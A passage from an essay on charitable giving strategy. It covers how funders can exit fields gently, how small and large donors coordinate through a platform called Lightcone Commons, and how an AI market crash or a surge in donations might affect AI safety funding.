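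A complete exit is easier to justify for research than for talks. Past research remains after a donor leaves, so the value of the next dollar hardly rises. MacArthur's exit from nuclear risk affected both, and was probably harder to justify for the talks.

A funder can also reduce the damage by planning its exit early. The founding funder of the budget institute said at the start that it wanted to reduce its support after two years. When Open Philanthropy stopped running its own criminal justice reform programme in 2021, it gave $50 million to a new organisation, Just Impact, to continue the work. The grant was expensive, but it kept experienced grantmakers in the field and gave grantees somewhere to apply.

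### Allowing for other donors

A $10,000 donation hardly changes the value of the next dollar in any field, so a donor giving that much should give it all to the best field rather than copy a large foundation's proportions. A foundation has to spread its money because its grants use up the best opportunities. Small donors also shouldn't spend too long choosing. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommends serious research for gifts that are large by the donor's standards, but only as much checking as is worth the time for smaller ones.

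Donors who can fill a field's whole funding gap need to know what other donors plan to give. Suppose three donors each notice that research on digital minds can absorb $15 million. If each gives that amount, the field receives $45 million, much of which is wasted, but if each expects the others to pay, the field receives nothing.

A platform launched in July 2026 is meant to prevent both outcomes. According to its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, it connects funders with projects and helps them share the costs. Each funder ranks its uses of money by applying the rule about the last dollar to projects. For instance, a funder might support project Alpha until another dollar there is only as good as a dollar for project Beta. *Lightcone Commons* explains that funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. Three donors with equal budgets would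 therefore each give $5 million to digital minds.

The results depend on the people who estimate these values. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) describes how little time evaluators had at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses a similar process. In 2026 they had over 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes on each. Zvi often spent much longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. This should improve their estimates, but a very young field may get no attention if no evaluator knows it.

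Donors also have to guess how much others will give later. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, shares Coefficient Giving's view that money is worth more before the expected surge in donations. The case for giving early is strongest for AI safety, where donors expect the most new money. It is weaker for a field that employees of AI companies may never choose to support, so donors there can wait for a better project.

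The new money may also fail to arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported Claude's estimate of 10 per cent and thought the probability might be higher. Chen suspects that the field's older donors have also invested heavily in AI, in which case a crash would reduce most of the field's funding at once.

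A 10 per cent chance of a crash changes the average value of research funding only a little. In an invented example, AI safety's stock will be $11 billion in two years without a crash and $5 billion with one. The possibility of a crash then raises the expected value of a dollar of research, measured by k/S at that date, by about 12 per cent. The risk matters much more to an organisation that has to pay salaries during a crash. A donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could promise to support such organisations if their other funders lose money.

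Small donors can sometimes fund work that large foundations can't. Astral Codex Ten points out that some partisan organisations and political candidates can't accept certain kinds of institutional money. A field can have billions of dollars and still be short of money for the work they do. Before giving, a small donor should ask which useful projects the large funders can't support, as well as how much the field receives.
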